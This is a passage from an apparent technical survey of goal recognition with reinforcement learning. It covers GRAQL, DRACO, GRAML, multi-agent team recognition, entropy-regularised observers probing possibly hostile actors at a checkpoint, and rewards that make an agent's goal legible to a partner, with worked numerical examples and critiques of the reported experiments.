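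After 100 demonstrations, the researchers measured how much reward each learner's policy would lose in the worst of 1,000 new environments. For one type of training set, IRL trained in a single environment lost 0.18 and behavioural cloning lost 0.15, so the learned reward transferred no better than copied behaviour. IRL that took demonstrations from all ten environments in turn lost only 0.03, and choosing the environments actively was slightly better still. Active choice helped more when some environments were much more informative than others. With 100 random mazes, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 demonstrations taken from the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes where the actor could not reach any goal, because the actor's aimless wandering there showed that it had no preference among the other cells.

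These experiments measured lost reward instead of recognition accuracy, and their simulated actors followed the assumed model exactly. Active choice also requires an actor who will give demonstrations on request. The owner of a household robot might agree to that, but an observer of intruders usually has to rely on existing records.

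## Training one policy per goal by reinforcement learning

An observer who has no records of the actor can generate a substitute in a simulator. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually learns to choose those that lead to more reward. The observer can train one policy for each candidate goal, rewarding the program for reaching that goal, and then check which policy best matches what the actor does. Unlike a planner, this method does not require anyone to write down the effects of each action, but it does require a simulator that responds to actions roughly as the real environment would.

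### A table of values for each goal

GRAQL, the system presented in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, uses a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a Q-value for every action in every state. When it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α sets the size of the change. The expression in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and its value in the table. At first only the last move before the goal gains any value, and later attempts carry that value back towards the start.

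The program receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. Once the values for C5 on the running grid have settled, a move into C5 is worth 100, a move that leaves one more step is worth 90, and a move that leaves two more steps is worth 81.

GRAQL trained each table for only 500 attempts. Increasing this to 30,000 made the learned plans about 5% shorter in some cases and about 5% longer in others. Whether the program had reached the goal at least once often mattered more than the number of attempts.

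GRAQL converts the Q-values into a policy by dividing each one by the total for its state:

π<sub>G</sub>(a | s) = Q<sub>G</sub>(s, a) / Σ Q<sub>G</sub>(s, a′).

### Three ways to score the observed steps

The developers tried three measures of how well a goal explains the observed steps (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on.

- MaxUtil adds up the Q-values of the observed actions, Σ Q<sub>G</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>), and selects the goal with the highest total.
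- KL-divergence treats the observations as a policy π<sub>O</sub> that almost always takes the observed action. It selects the goal with the smallest Σ π<sub>G</sub>(a | s<sub>i</sub>) log [π<sub>G</sub>(a | s<sub>i</sub>) / π<sub>O</sub>(a | s<sub>i</sub>)], summed over the observed states and all the actions in each.
- Divergence Point finds the first step t at which π<sub>G</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) ≤ δ, where δ is a small threshold, and selects the goal for which this happens latest.

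The published formula for KL-divergence includes only the observed action at each step. Read literally, it would give a better score to a policy that assigns each observed action a probability of 0.37 than to one that assigns each a probability of 1, so the version here sums over all actions.

Suppose the observer sees three steps, each with two available actions, and the candidate goals are X and Y. The Q-values in this table are invented.

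| Step | X: action taken | X: other action | π<sub>X</sub> of action taken | Y: action taken | Y: other action | π<sub>Y</sub> of action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

MaxUtil gives X a total of 16 and Y a total of 11, so it selects X. For KL-divergence, let π<sub>O</sub> give the observed action a probability of 0.99 and the other action 0.01. The third step then adds 0.8 log(0.8/0.99) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.01) = 0.43 to the distance for Y. Over all three steps, the distances are 4.9 for X and 2.0 for Y, so KL-divergence selects Y. Divergence Point with δ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, gives a tie because no probability falls that low.

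MaxUtil ranks X above Y because X has larger Q-values overall, as a nearer goal would. X therefore scores higher even while the actor's choices become worse for reaching it. Multiplying the probabilities, as in Bayes' rule, gives likelihoods of 0.12 for X and 0.38 for Y, and a posterior of 0.76 for Y.

### Comparison with a planner

The developers compared GRAQL with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 recogniser on 210 problems, each with four candidate goals chosen to be easily confused. The actor stacked blocks, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or crossed a grid. In the noisy problems, it took two wrong actions and then needed two more actions to recover. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over problems with 10% to 100% of the steps visible for the tests without noise, and over only those with 50% and 100% visible for the tests with noise.

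| Problems | MaxUtil | KL-divergence | Divergence Point | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Hanoi | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Grid | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Blocks, noisy | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Hanoi, noisy | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Grid, noisy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

KL-divergence was the best measure overall without noise, and it identified every goal when all the steps were visible. But it was sensitive to wrong actions. In the blocks problems with half the steps visible, noise lowered its score from 1.00 to 0.40. On the noisy grid, the planner did better than all three measures.

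The planner scored low partly because of how it handles ties. With 10% of the steps visible in the Hanoi problems, it always included the true goal in its answer but returned more than three of the four candidates on average. An observer might prefer that to a confident guess, but it lowers the F1 score. GRAQL also received the state at each step, such as the arrangement of the blocks, while the planner received only the actions. When the developers gave MaxUtil only the actions, it still did well on the blocks and Hanoi problems, but its precision on the grid fell to 0.23, about the same as guessing.

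### Networks for continuous movement

A robot arm can be in infinitely many positions, so a table can't have an entry for each. DRACO, the system in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, replaces the table with two neural networks per goal. The policy network takes in a state, which can be an image or a list of joint positions, and outputs a distribution over actions. The critic network estimates how much reward will follow from a state, which helps to train the policy network. (In machine learning the policy network is called the "actor", but it is part of the observer's software and has nothing to do with the actor being observed.)

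For each goal, the reward for an action is the negative of the distance between the resulting state and the goal. This gives the program some guidance at every step, whereas GRAQL's program learns nothing until it first reaches the goal.

DRACO has two main measures of the distance between the observed actions and a policy. The Wasserstein measure draws an action ã<sub>i</sub> from the policy at each observed state and averages the differences |a<sub>i</sub> − ã<sub>i</sub>|. The Z-score measure uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the policy's actions in that state, and averages

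|a<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>G</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>)| / σ<sub>G</sub>(s<sub>i</sub>).

A softmin function turns the distances into likelihoods, with smaller distances giving higher ones, and Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose the observed action is 0.7, the policy for X has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy for Y has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The Z-scores are 2 for X and 1 for Y, so Y is the better match by that measure. The average distance to a sampled action is about 0.20 for X and 0.47 for Y, so X is the better match by the Wasserstein measure. A policy with widely spread actions gets a low Z-score for almost anything the actor does, so the Z-score measure depends on how well the program has learned the spread. In the robot-arm tests, the Z-score measure did better only after about 150,000 training attempts.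 The Wasserstein measure did better when there was less training, the actions were noisy or fewer than half the steps were visible.

On small grids, DRACO worked from images, GRAQL from coordinates and the planner from a complete hand-written model. All three identified every goal once half the steps were visible. With 10% of the steps visible and two goals on an open grid, the F1 scores were 1.00 for DRACO, 0.75 for GRAQL and 0.67 for the planner. But on a grid with lava to avoid, the planner scored 0.87, DRACO 0.60 and GRAQL 0.56.

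DRACO was also more confident than GRAQL. The developers measured confidence as the gap between the two highest posteriors divided by the highest, and it averaged 71% for DRACO and 9% for GRAQL. They count this in DRACO's favour, but on the lava grid with 10% of the steps visible, DRACO's confidence was 81% while its F1 score was only 0.60. GRAQL's confidence was probably low because of how it converts Q-values into policies. These tests used a discount factor of 0.99, so a wrong step that adds two moves lowers a Q-value by only 2%. For an actor in D3 heading for C5 on the running grid, the resulting policy would give each of the two good moves a probability of 25.3% and each of the two bad moves 24.7%.

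To run on the robot arm, GRAQL needed the space divided into small cells. DRACO's scores were similar or higher, often much higher. Its training took 14 minutes on average, compared with more than 18 hours for GRAQL, and its networks needed 8 megabytes instead of about 3,200. DRACO used a graphics processor, unlike GRAQL. Both recognised a goal in about 0.1 seconds, while the planner took 2 seconds.

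### When new goals appear

Both systems must train again whenever someone adds a candidate goal. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call the wider problem online dynamic goal recognition. In their example, an observer first wants to know which town a conference visitor is heading for, then which attraction there, and then which exhibition in a museum. The possible movements stay the same, but the list of goals changes. The paper divides the observer's work into learning the environment, adapting to a new set of goals, and inferring the goal from observations. GRAQL infers goals quickly but adapts slowly, while a planner needs no adaptation but does most of its computation during inference.

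Their own method trains Q-functions for a few base goals and mixes them to approximate one for a new goal:

Q<sub>new</sub>(s, a) = Σ w<sub>i</sub> Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a) / Σ w<sub>i</sub>.

The weight w<sub>i</sub> depends on the angle between the direction from s to base goal i and the direction from s to the new goal. It is 2.72 if the directions are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 0.37 if they are opposite. Adapting to a new goal took 1.56 seconds, compared with 485 seconds for training in GRAQL. On an open 8-by-8 grid the average F1 score was 0.95, slightly below GRAQL's 0.98. But the straight-line direction to a goal is a poor guide in a building with many walls, and the researchers expect the method to fail where Q-values change abruptly from one state to the next.

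Another option is to train one goal-conditioned policy for all goals, π(a | s, G), which takes the goal as an extra input. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition* (Elhadad and Mirsky, 2025) trained one in a four-room maze with continuous positions. It used hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt as a successful example of reaching some other goal. The policy needed about 2 million updates to work well for goals anywhere in the maze. A policy for one fixed goal needed about 300,000 in one run, but in a second run with a different random seed it had not learned the task after 2 million. If every single-goal policy needed only 300,000 updates, the shared policy would save training time from the seventh goal onwards.

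### Learning which paths belong together

*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) avoids training a policy for each new goal. It trains a network to judge whether two paths lead to the same goal, and then needs only an example path for each candidate goal.

The training data come from agents that the observer has trained to reach various base goals. The researchers pair up partial paths and label each pair 1 if both lead to the same goal and 0 otherwise. A recurrent network, which reads a path step by step, turns each path into a list of numbers v. The similarity of two paths is

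ŷ = exp(−Σ |v₁[k] − v₂[k]|),

which is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. The training loss for a pair with label y is −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]. For two paths to the same goal, this is simply the distance between their lists, so training pulls them together. For paths to different goals, the loss is largest when the lists are close, so training pushes them apart. To recognise a goal, the observer compares the actor's path with the examples for each candidate and picks the goal with the highest average similarity.

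The examples can come from an expert, a planner or a goal-conditioned policy. With a goal-conditioned policy, adaptation took 36 seconds in a car-parking task and 87 seconds for a robot arm. DRACO needed ten hours to learn five parking goals. When an expert provides the examples, the researchers count the adaptation time as zero, which leaves out the expert's work.

*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on a common set of tasks. The table gives the accuracy of four of them after the first half of the actor's path.

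| Task | DRACO, one policy per goal | DRACO, one shared policy | GRAML, shared policy | GRAML, separate base policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Parking | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Four-room maze | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Maze with obstacle | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The shared version of DRACO did very badly in the mazes. Its accuracy was the same whether it saw 30% of the path or all of it, so it apparently had not learned to behave differently for different goals. This may be due to insufficient training, since the shared policies were trained for 1 million steps, half the number of updates that Elhadad and Mirsky's policy needed in a four-room maze.

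GRAML adapts much faster than DRACO with separate policies, but its accuracy ranges from no worse to much worse. The original GRAML experiments favoured GRAML in the parking task, with an accuracy of 0.89 against 0.71 for full paths, but they compared it with the shared version of DRACO. In the later benchmark, DRACO with separate policies reached at least 0.95 in that task at every level of visibility. GRAML's accuracy rose with more base goals in training and fell with more candidate goals.

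### Recognising teams

A shared policy is almost unavoidable when there are thousands of candidates. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) studies four agents stacking blocks in two teams of two. The observer must infer who is working together and what each team is building. There are six ways to divide the agents into teams and 1,092 possible stacks per team, which makes 6 × 1,092², or about 7.15 million, combinations.

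Their policy takes both the candidate team and its goal as inputs. The score of a combination is the sum of log π over the observed actions, with a lower limit on each probability so that one unexpected action can't rule out a combination. Since this sum splits into one part for each team, the observer needs only 6 × 2 × 1,092 = 13,104 team scores to find the best combination. The sum splits this way only if the observer can score each team without knowing the other's goal, which the researchers ensured by giving each team its own blocks. A search method that skips divisions that can't have the highest score made recognition 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as an exhaustive search using the same scores.

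The observer identified the correct teams and goals by the end of every test, even when 20% of the steps were random. However, there were only five test runs at each noise level. The observer took an average of 6.4 steps to identify both goals in runs that averaged 7.0 steps, so the stacks were nearly complete by then. The final score also penalizes any goal the team has not achieved, so the last answer depends partly on seeing the finished stacks.

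### When the actor differs from the trained agent

Like inverse planning, these systems work only if the actor behaves roughly like the agent in the observer's model, which here is an agent trained on a reward the observer chose. According to the DRACO paper, the policies don't have to be optimal, as long as the actor's behaviour is closer to the policy for its true goal than to the policy for any other candidate.

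This condition becomes harder to meet as the number of candidates grows. When Elhadad and colleagues gave GRAQL 30% of the path, its F1 score was lower for the actor that turned on the spot than for the efficient one. The difference was 0.07 with two candidates, 0.15 with four and 0.30 with six.

Random mistakes do less harm if the observer sees enough of the path for them to average out. DRACO's scores for the robot arm hardly changed when its developers added wrong actions to 10% or 20% of the states, but that test used the whole movement. With only 2% of a noisy movement visible, DRACO scored well below imitation learning in the test by Elhadad and colleagues.

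A consistent preference does not average out, and the trained agent may have its own preferences. DRACO's reward counts the distance to the goal at every step, so the trained agent favours whichever of two equally long routes gets close to the goal earlier. An actor who cares only about arriving has no reason to prefer either route.

Other preferences arise by chance during training. Elhadad and colleagues counted GRAQL's visits to each cell and found signs that it had mostly learned to start east for both goals, although a route starting north was just as short for one of them. Suppose a policy for C5 on the running grid has learned to go up twice and then right twice. If an actor goes right first, the observer may wrongly reject C5, because the policy gives that move a low probability. A planner-based observer would not make this mistake, because both routes are equally efficient. Adding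 an entropy term to the reward can keep both routes in the policy by favouring varied behaviour.

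## Deep reinforcement learning with entropy and information terms

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a program for varied behaviour as well as for doing its task. The entropy of a policy π in state s is

H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

Xu and Yin used entropy to measure uncertainty about the goal. Here it measures uncertainty in the choice of action. The program maximises its expected reward plus σ times this entropy, where σ sets the weight given to variety. Maximum-entropy IRL uses the same principle to describe recorded behaviour, whereas this program uses it to generate new behaviour.

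Researchers have used regularisers of this kind to train both the observer and the actor in goal recognition. Shen and How add an entropy term to the observer's training so that a hostile actor can't easily predict how the observer will test it. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) train the actor with a term that measures how much its behaviour reveals about its goal, so that a partner can infer that goal.

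### Testing an actor at a checkpoint

Shen and How's observer guards a checkpoint that an actor is approaching. The actor is either neutral or hostile, and the observer has to find out which. In each round the observer chooses one of three signals, and the actor responds by staying where it is or moving one step closer.

| Signal | Chance that a neutral actor stays | Cost if the actor is neutral |
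|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | 0.60 | 0.1 |
| Loudspeaker | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Flare | 0.90 | 0.7 |

The costs discourage the observer from alarming harmless people. Signals to a hostile actor cost nothing.

Let b be the posterior probability that the actor is hostile. In each round the observer receives

b log b + (1 − b) log(1 − b) − cost of the signal.

The first two terms are the negative of the belief's entropy. They reduce the observer's reward by 0.69 when the belief is 0.5 and by 0.33 when it is 0.9, so the observer gains by becoming more certain. But a belief of 0.1 also reduces the reward by 0.33, even if the actor is hostile. The reward depends on how certain the observer is, not on whether it is right, so a poor model of the actor could lead the observer to be confident in a wrong belief.

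### A family of hostile actors

To reduce that risk, Shen and How train the observer against many simulated hostile actors. Each one combines two policies. The first is the noisily rational policy π<sub>β</sub>, proportional to exp(βQ), for an actor who wants to get close to the checkpoint quickly. The second is the neutral policy from the table, which a hostile actor might imitate to avoid suspicion. The combined policy π minimises

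KL(π ‖ π<sub>β</sub>) + w KL(π ‖ π<sub>neutral</sub>),

where KL is the divergence between two policies and w sets how closely the actor imitates neutral behaviour. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

π(a | s) ∝ π<sub>β</sub>(a | s)<sup>1/(1+w)</sup> × π<sub>neutral</sub>(a | s)<sup>w/(1+w)</sup>.

Suppose the first policy moves closer with probability 0.9 whatever the signal, and a neutral actor moves closer with probability 0.1 after a flare. After a flare, the hostile actor then moves closer with probability 0.50 if w = 1 and 0.32 if w = 2.

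With w = 1, an actor who moves closer after a flare raises the observer's belief from 0.5 to 0.83. After a hand signal, the same movement raises it only to 0.64, because neutral actors often ignore hand signals too. The flare gives stronger evidence, but its penalty is seven times as large if the actor is harmless.

For each simulated hostile actor, the training program draws β and w at random between 1 and 2. The observer updates b with a single hostile policy, averaged over all values of β and w, instead of estimating them.

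### Soft Q-learning

The observer learns its policy by soft Q-learning, a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Its objective is to maximise

Σ E[γ<sup>t</sup> (r(b<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) + σ H(π(· | b<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t</sub>)))],

where the sum runs over the rounds t. The policy depends on the belief b as well as the visible state s, which here is the actor's distance from the checkpoint. Training repeatedly applies two updates:

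Q(b, s, a) ← r(b, s, a) + γ E[V(b′, s′)]

V(b, s) ← σ log Σ exp(Q(b, s, a) / σ).

V is the soft value, a smoothed version of the highest Q-value, and two neural networks represent Q and V. The policy is then

π(a | b, s) = exp([Q(b, s, a) − V(b, s)] / σ).

This is the formula for the noisily rational actor, with 1/σ in place of β. Inverse planning uses it to allow for an actor's mistakes, whereas Shen and How's observer deliberately randomizes its choices.

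Suppose two probes have Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8. With σ = 0.25, the value used in the experiment, V is 1.09 and the observer chooses the better probe 69% of the time. With σ = 0.05 it would do so 98% of the time, and with σ = 1 only 55%.

### Results at the checkpoint

The actor starts 12 steps away and the game lasts ten rounds, so it can't reach the checkpoint, and the experiment measures only recognition, not defence. Shen and How compared their observer with a chance-constrained planner, which allows for small errors in the modelled reactions. The planner compares signals by the total reward it can expect to exceed with 95% probability, and chooses the signal for which that reward is highest. It always chooses the same signal for a given belief and distance.

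Neither observer had encountered the two test actors before. The first actor could see the observer's belief and used soft Q-learning to learn to lower the observer's reward while getting close to the checkpoint. Shen and How tried 21 balances between these two aims. The new method did slightly better than the planner at every balance. They suggest this advantage came from training against a varied family of actors.

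The second test actor followed a hand-written rule of moving closer while the observer's belief was below a threshold and stopping when it rose above. The planner did much worse against this actor. It used a hand signal when its belief was low and the loudspeaker when its belief was high, and never fired a flare, so the actor could control the belief by choosing when to stop. The trained observer's random choices made this tactic less effective.

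The rule has a weakness that probably exaggerates the difference. After a flare, this actor always moves closer, which a neutral actor does only one time in ten, so any observer who sometimes fires flares will soon become suspicious, even if its flares are fully predictable. Shen and How didn't test an observer trained on the same actors without the entropy term, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unpredictability from that of using flares. For this actor they also report only the average final belief in hostility, a measure on which an observer who suspected everyone would score perfectly.

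They expected planning with a fixed model to work best when the model is right, but to deteriorate quickly when it is wrong. They had doubts about equilibrium strategies, which are robust but make poor use of a good model, and expected their own method to fall between the two. To support this, they measured how far each test actor's behaviour departed from the assumed hostile policy, and found that their method's advantage over the planner generally grew with this distance.

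This is evidence that their method tolerates a wrong model better than the planner does. The experiment didn't include an equilibrium strategy, so it can't show how one would compare. The planner never performed better, so the expected advantage of a fixed model didn't appear. The checkpoint is also a very small problem, with two types of actor, three signals and two reactions. A larger one would have many possible goals and far more ways for an actor to depart from the model.

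### How much randomness helps

Theory suggests that the entropy term provides some protection. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that maximum-entropy training is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function from a set around the original one.

The example with two probes shows how this works. Let the adversary lower their values by c₁ and c₂, where a negative number raises the value, subject to

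exp(c₁ / σ) + exp(c₂ / σ) ≤ 2.

The adversary must therefore raise one value to lower the other. If the observer always chooses the better probe, the adversary can reduce that probe's value from 1.0 to about 0.83. If the observer chooses it 69% of the time, the adversary can do no better than make both probes worth 0.92. Mixing probes therefore improves the observer's guaranteed result, much as mixing did for the guard in the equilibrium games.

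An actor who reacts unexpectedly changes the results of the observer's actions, which is a different kind of disturbance. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the proof to such changes, but only for a program that trains on a more pessimistic version of the reward. Shen and How train on the ordinary reward, so this guarantee doesn't directly cover their observer. Eysenbach and Levine also find that σ has to be relatively large for the protection to matter.

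A large σ can itself cause failures. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small example in which a program chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The program should choose the good state and then take one of the actions that earn 1.

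With σ = 1, however, the soft values are about −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one. The program therefore chooses the bad state, accepting a guaranteed loss because it can then act completely at random. More training doesn't help, since this is the correct solution to the problem with the entropy term. By the same formula, σ = 0.25 would give about 0.6 and −0.8, and the program would choose the good state. An observer whose probes can do serious harm faces the same difficulty, because the σ that makes it hard to exploit may also lead it to choose harmful probes.

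### Learning the hostile actor as well

Shen and How still had to write the model of the hostile actor by hand. In *Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (2019), they replace that model with actors that learn by playing against the observer. The actor is now an ally or an enemy heading for its home base, and the observer can tag it before it gets there. Tagging an enemy earns 10 points, tagging an ally loses 20, and each attempt subtracts 0.2.

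The observer can use a probe that identifies the actor's type correctly 80% of the time. If the observer's belief that the actor is an enemy is 0.5, tagging loses 5.2 points on average. If one probe then indicates an enemy, the belief rises to 0.8 and tagging gains 3.8 points on average. The first probe deducts 0.25 points, and each further probe deducts 0.25 more than the last, so the observer has to decide when to stop probing.

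The observer trains against several learned enemies, which range from short-sighted to far-sighted, and uses their average policy to update its belief. Shen and How compared this with training against a single enemy, and with a recurrent network that has no explicit belief. In the final test, each trained observer faced a new actor trained specifically against it. The table gives the observer's average reward, which is negative because it also includes a penalty for the observer's distance from the actor.

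| Observer | In training | Against the new actor |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, several enemies | −13.2 | −14.4 |
| Belief, one enemy | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| Recurrent network, several enemies | −16.5 | −17.7 |
| Recurrent network, one enemy | −17.2 | −16.8 |

The observer trained against one enemy did best in training but lost much of its advantage against a new enemy, because it had learned to beat a particular opponent. Training against several enemies reduced this problem for the observer with an explicit belief, but the recurrent network did slightly worse with several enemies than with one.

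An actor who doesn't know about the observer can't exploit its habits, so the observer doesn't need to be unpredictable. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* covers this case. Its observer moves around a grid to keep the actor in view. At each step, it receives a reward equal to the sum of its squared posteriors over the goals, Σ b(G)². With two goals, the reward is 0.5 when the observer considers them equally likely and 0.82 when it assigns a probability of 0.9 to one of them. The observer plans by tree search, without training a policy.

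The simple rule of moving towards the actor's most likely position often worked as well as tree search. On 20-by-20 grids where the actor started ten cells away, the rule led to the true goal in 60% of tasks and tree search in 30%. When the actor started three cells away, the rule did so in 80% and tree search in 86%. Tree search looked only about four steps ahead on these grids, which was often too few to find the actor.

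### Rewarding an actor for a readable goal

Strouse and colleagues consider an actor who knows the goal and a partner who has to infer it. They train the actor alone, without a model of the partner, and add to its reward a measure of how much its actions reveal. This measure is the mutual information between goal and action in each state:

I(A; G | S) = Σ P(G) Σ p(s | G) KL(π<sub>G</sub>(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)).

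The first sum runs over goals and the second over states, with p(s | G) giving how often the actor visits state s when its goal is G. The policy π₀ doesn't depend on the goal. It is the average of the actor's policies for all the goals,

π₀(a | s) = Σ P(G) π<sub>G</sub>(a | s),

and describes what someone who didn't know the goal would expect the actor to do. If the actor behaves the same way for every goal, each π<sub>G</sub> equals π₀ and the information is zero.

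Suppose the goals are in the top left and top right corners of a grid and are equally likely. If the actor always moves left for the left goal and right for the right goal, π₀ gives each move a probability of 1/2 and the divergence is 1 bit, enough to identify the goal. If the actor moves up 20% of the time for either goal and otherwise moves toward the goal's side, the divergence is 0.8 bits.

In training, the actor receives its usual reward plus κ times the divergence at each step, where κ is a weight. If κ is positive, the actor learns to reveal its goal in its current state and to move to states where it can reveal more. A negative κ makes the goal harder to recognize.

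Strouse and colleagues tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with goals in the two top corners, each worth 1 point when it was the true goal. With κ = 0.025, the actor usually moved sideways first, so its first action revealed the goal. Without the information term, its mix of early and late turns depended on chance events in training. With information measured in nats, the bonus was at most 0.017 per step, so it mainly affected the choice between equally short routes.

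They then trained a partner to infer the goal from the actor's moves and reach it too. For each version of the method, they trained five actors, with ten partners per actor, and kept the best partner. The partners' results hardly varied between runs with the cooperative actors, but with actors trained without the term, the results varied more and the partners were somewhat slower. In a second game, with keys and doors, the term didn't change the actor's route because the shortest path already revealed the goal.

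If a partner can't see the actor's actions, the actor can use the information in its states instead:

I(S; G) = E[log (p(s | G) / p(s))].

This rewards the actor for visiting places that it seldom visits when it has another goal. The training program has to count those visits, which is harder in large environments.

Both measures describe how much an ideal observer could infer, and a real partner may infer less. The formulas also don't require signals that an outsider would understand. An actor that always stepped right first when its goal was on the left, and left first when its goal was on the right, would provide as much information as one that stepped toward its goal. The detour reduces the actor's reward, which discourages such codes but doesn't rule them out. Strouse's partners trained with the actor they were observing, so they could have learned such a code. A planner-based observer,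 or a person seeing the actor for the first time, would be misled.

### Readability for a particular reader

Later methods avoid this problem by training the actor with a model of its observer. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader that knows which of four exits to use and a follower that has to meet it there. In the paper's opening example, the leader takes a longer route that rules out another exit early, which reduces the pair's total from 18 moves to 16.

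The leader receives a bonus whenever an action brings the follower's belief closer to the true goal. The natural form of this bonus is

κ [log b<sub>t</sub>(G) − log b<sub>t−1</sub>(G)],

where b<sub>t</sub>(G) is the follower's posterior for the true goal after step t. (The published formula uses a divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, which would be infinite whenever the follower was unsure.) Because the leader earns only the change in belief, it can't collect an endless reward by repeating a clear gesture. With four equally likely exits and no discounting, the bonuses add up to at most κ log 4.

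Without the bonus, the follower predicted the correct exit in fewer than 70% of episodes and needed nearly half the journey to identify it. As κ increased, the share of correct predictions rose to nearly 100%, and the follower needed only about a quarter of the journey. The average score was 0.89, against 0.54 for the best comparison method. But raising κ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score, even though it made the goal clearer. At κ = 0.1, the formula above gives a total bonus of up to 0.14, which exceeds the 0.1 penalty for each move, so the leader can gain from an unnecessary step. The gains were smaller with other learning algorithms. With SARSA, the success rate rose only from 15% to 20%.

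*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) also trains a leader for a follower who infers its goal. At each step, the leader's reward is the posterior probability that an observer would assign to the true goal after seeing only that action. On the running grid, with the noisily rational model and β = 1, an actor heading for B1 would receive 0.79 for a first step left and 0.33 for a first step up. A first step right would receive less than either, so this reward favours signals that an ordinary observer would understand.

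Faria and colleagues first trained deep networks for a task in which two agents had to meet at each of six food items in turn. They ran 250 simulations for each of seven grid sizes. On grids up to 8 by 8, the follower identified the next item up to one step sooner than with an ordinary efficient leader. On the larger grids, it did so about 8 to 17 steps sooner, and the pair finished the whole task significantly faster.

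The benefit was less reliable when the pair had to catch seven fleeing prey. Readable leaders reduced the average time from about 113 steps to 90 on a 10-by-10 grid, but made no significant difference on the two larger grids. The researchers suggest that a leader's signalling gives the prey time to gather, and propose switching to efficient behaviour when this starts. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* describes the same trade-off in planning, where an actor can keep making its goal clearer by accepting a more costly plan.

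How readable an actor's behavior is also depends on what the observer can see. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) includes a maze of corridors in which the observer sees only three cells. In one task, the best route passes through a visible cell early to reduce the observer's uncertainty, even though the actor then has to cross an empty room.

The readers in all these experiments were programs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, tested readable motion on people who were steering a robot arm with a joystick. The robot infers which object the user wants and helps to reach it, but the user can't tell what it has inferred if two objects lie in the same direction. The robot therefore chooses each movement a by maximising

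λ [log π(a | s, G) − log max π(a | s, G′)] + Q(a, s, G),

where G is the inferred goal, the maximum runs over the other candidates G′, and Q is higher the closer the movement brings the arm to G. The first part is large when the movement would be much more likely for G than for its closest rival. The robot calculates this afresh at each step, without reinforcement learning, because it can't predict what the user will do next.

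In studies with 20 people in a simulation and 15 using a real arm, users understood the robot's inference better and spent less effort on control than with ordinary assistance. They could let go of the joystick sooner if the robot had inferred the right object, or correct it before the arm had gone far if the inference was wrong.

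## Does the actor take its observer into account?

A robot arm can deliberately make its goal clear by moving so that its user can tell what the arm has inferred. The intruder in Ang's games deliberately hides its goal, and the simulated actors in Ramírez and Geffner's tests do neither. The same step can mean different things in these cases, so an observer has to make an assumption about whether the actor is showing its goal, hiding it or doing neither before it can calculate a likelihood.

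### What recognisers assume

*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) surveys recognisers that compare an actor's behaviour with plans or landmarks from a model of the environment. It identifies 20 assumptions, many of which researchers leave unstated. It uses the traditional classes of keyhole, intended and deceptive (or obstructed) recognition to describe the actor's attitude to the observer. The keyhole class includes actors who know about the observer but don't react.

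Keyhole recognition is the default. Only four of the 20 recogniser entries in the survey's comparison allow for anything else, and three of those are for work by Masters and Sardina.

The classes describe what the observer assumes, and the observer may be wrong. Masters and Vered call an observer naive if it always assumes keyhole recognition. Researchers who study deception commonly assume a naive observer. In 2021, Masters and Vered knew of no deceptive planner based on goal recognition that was designed for any other kind of observer.

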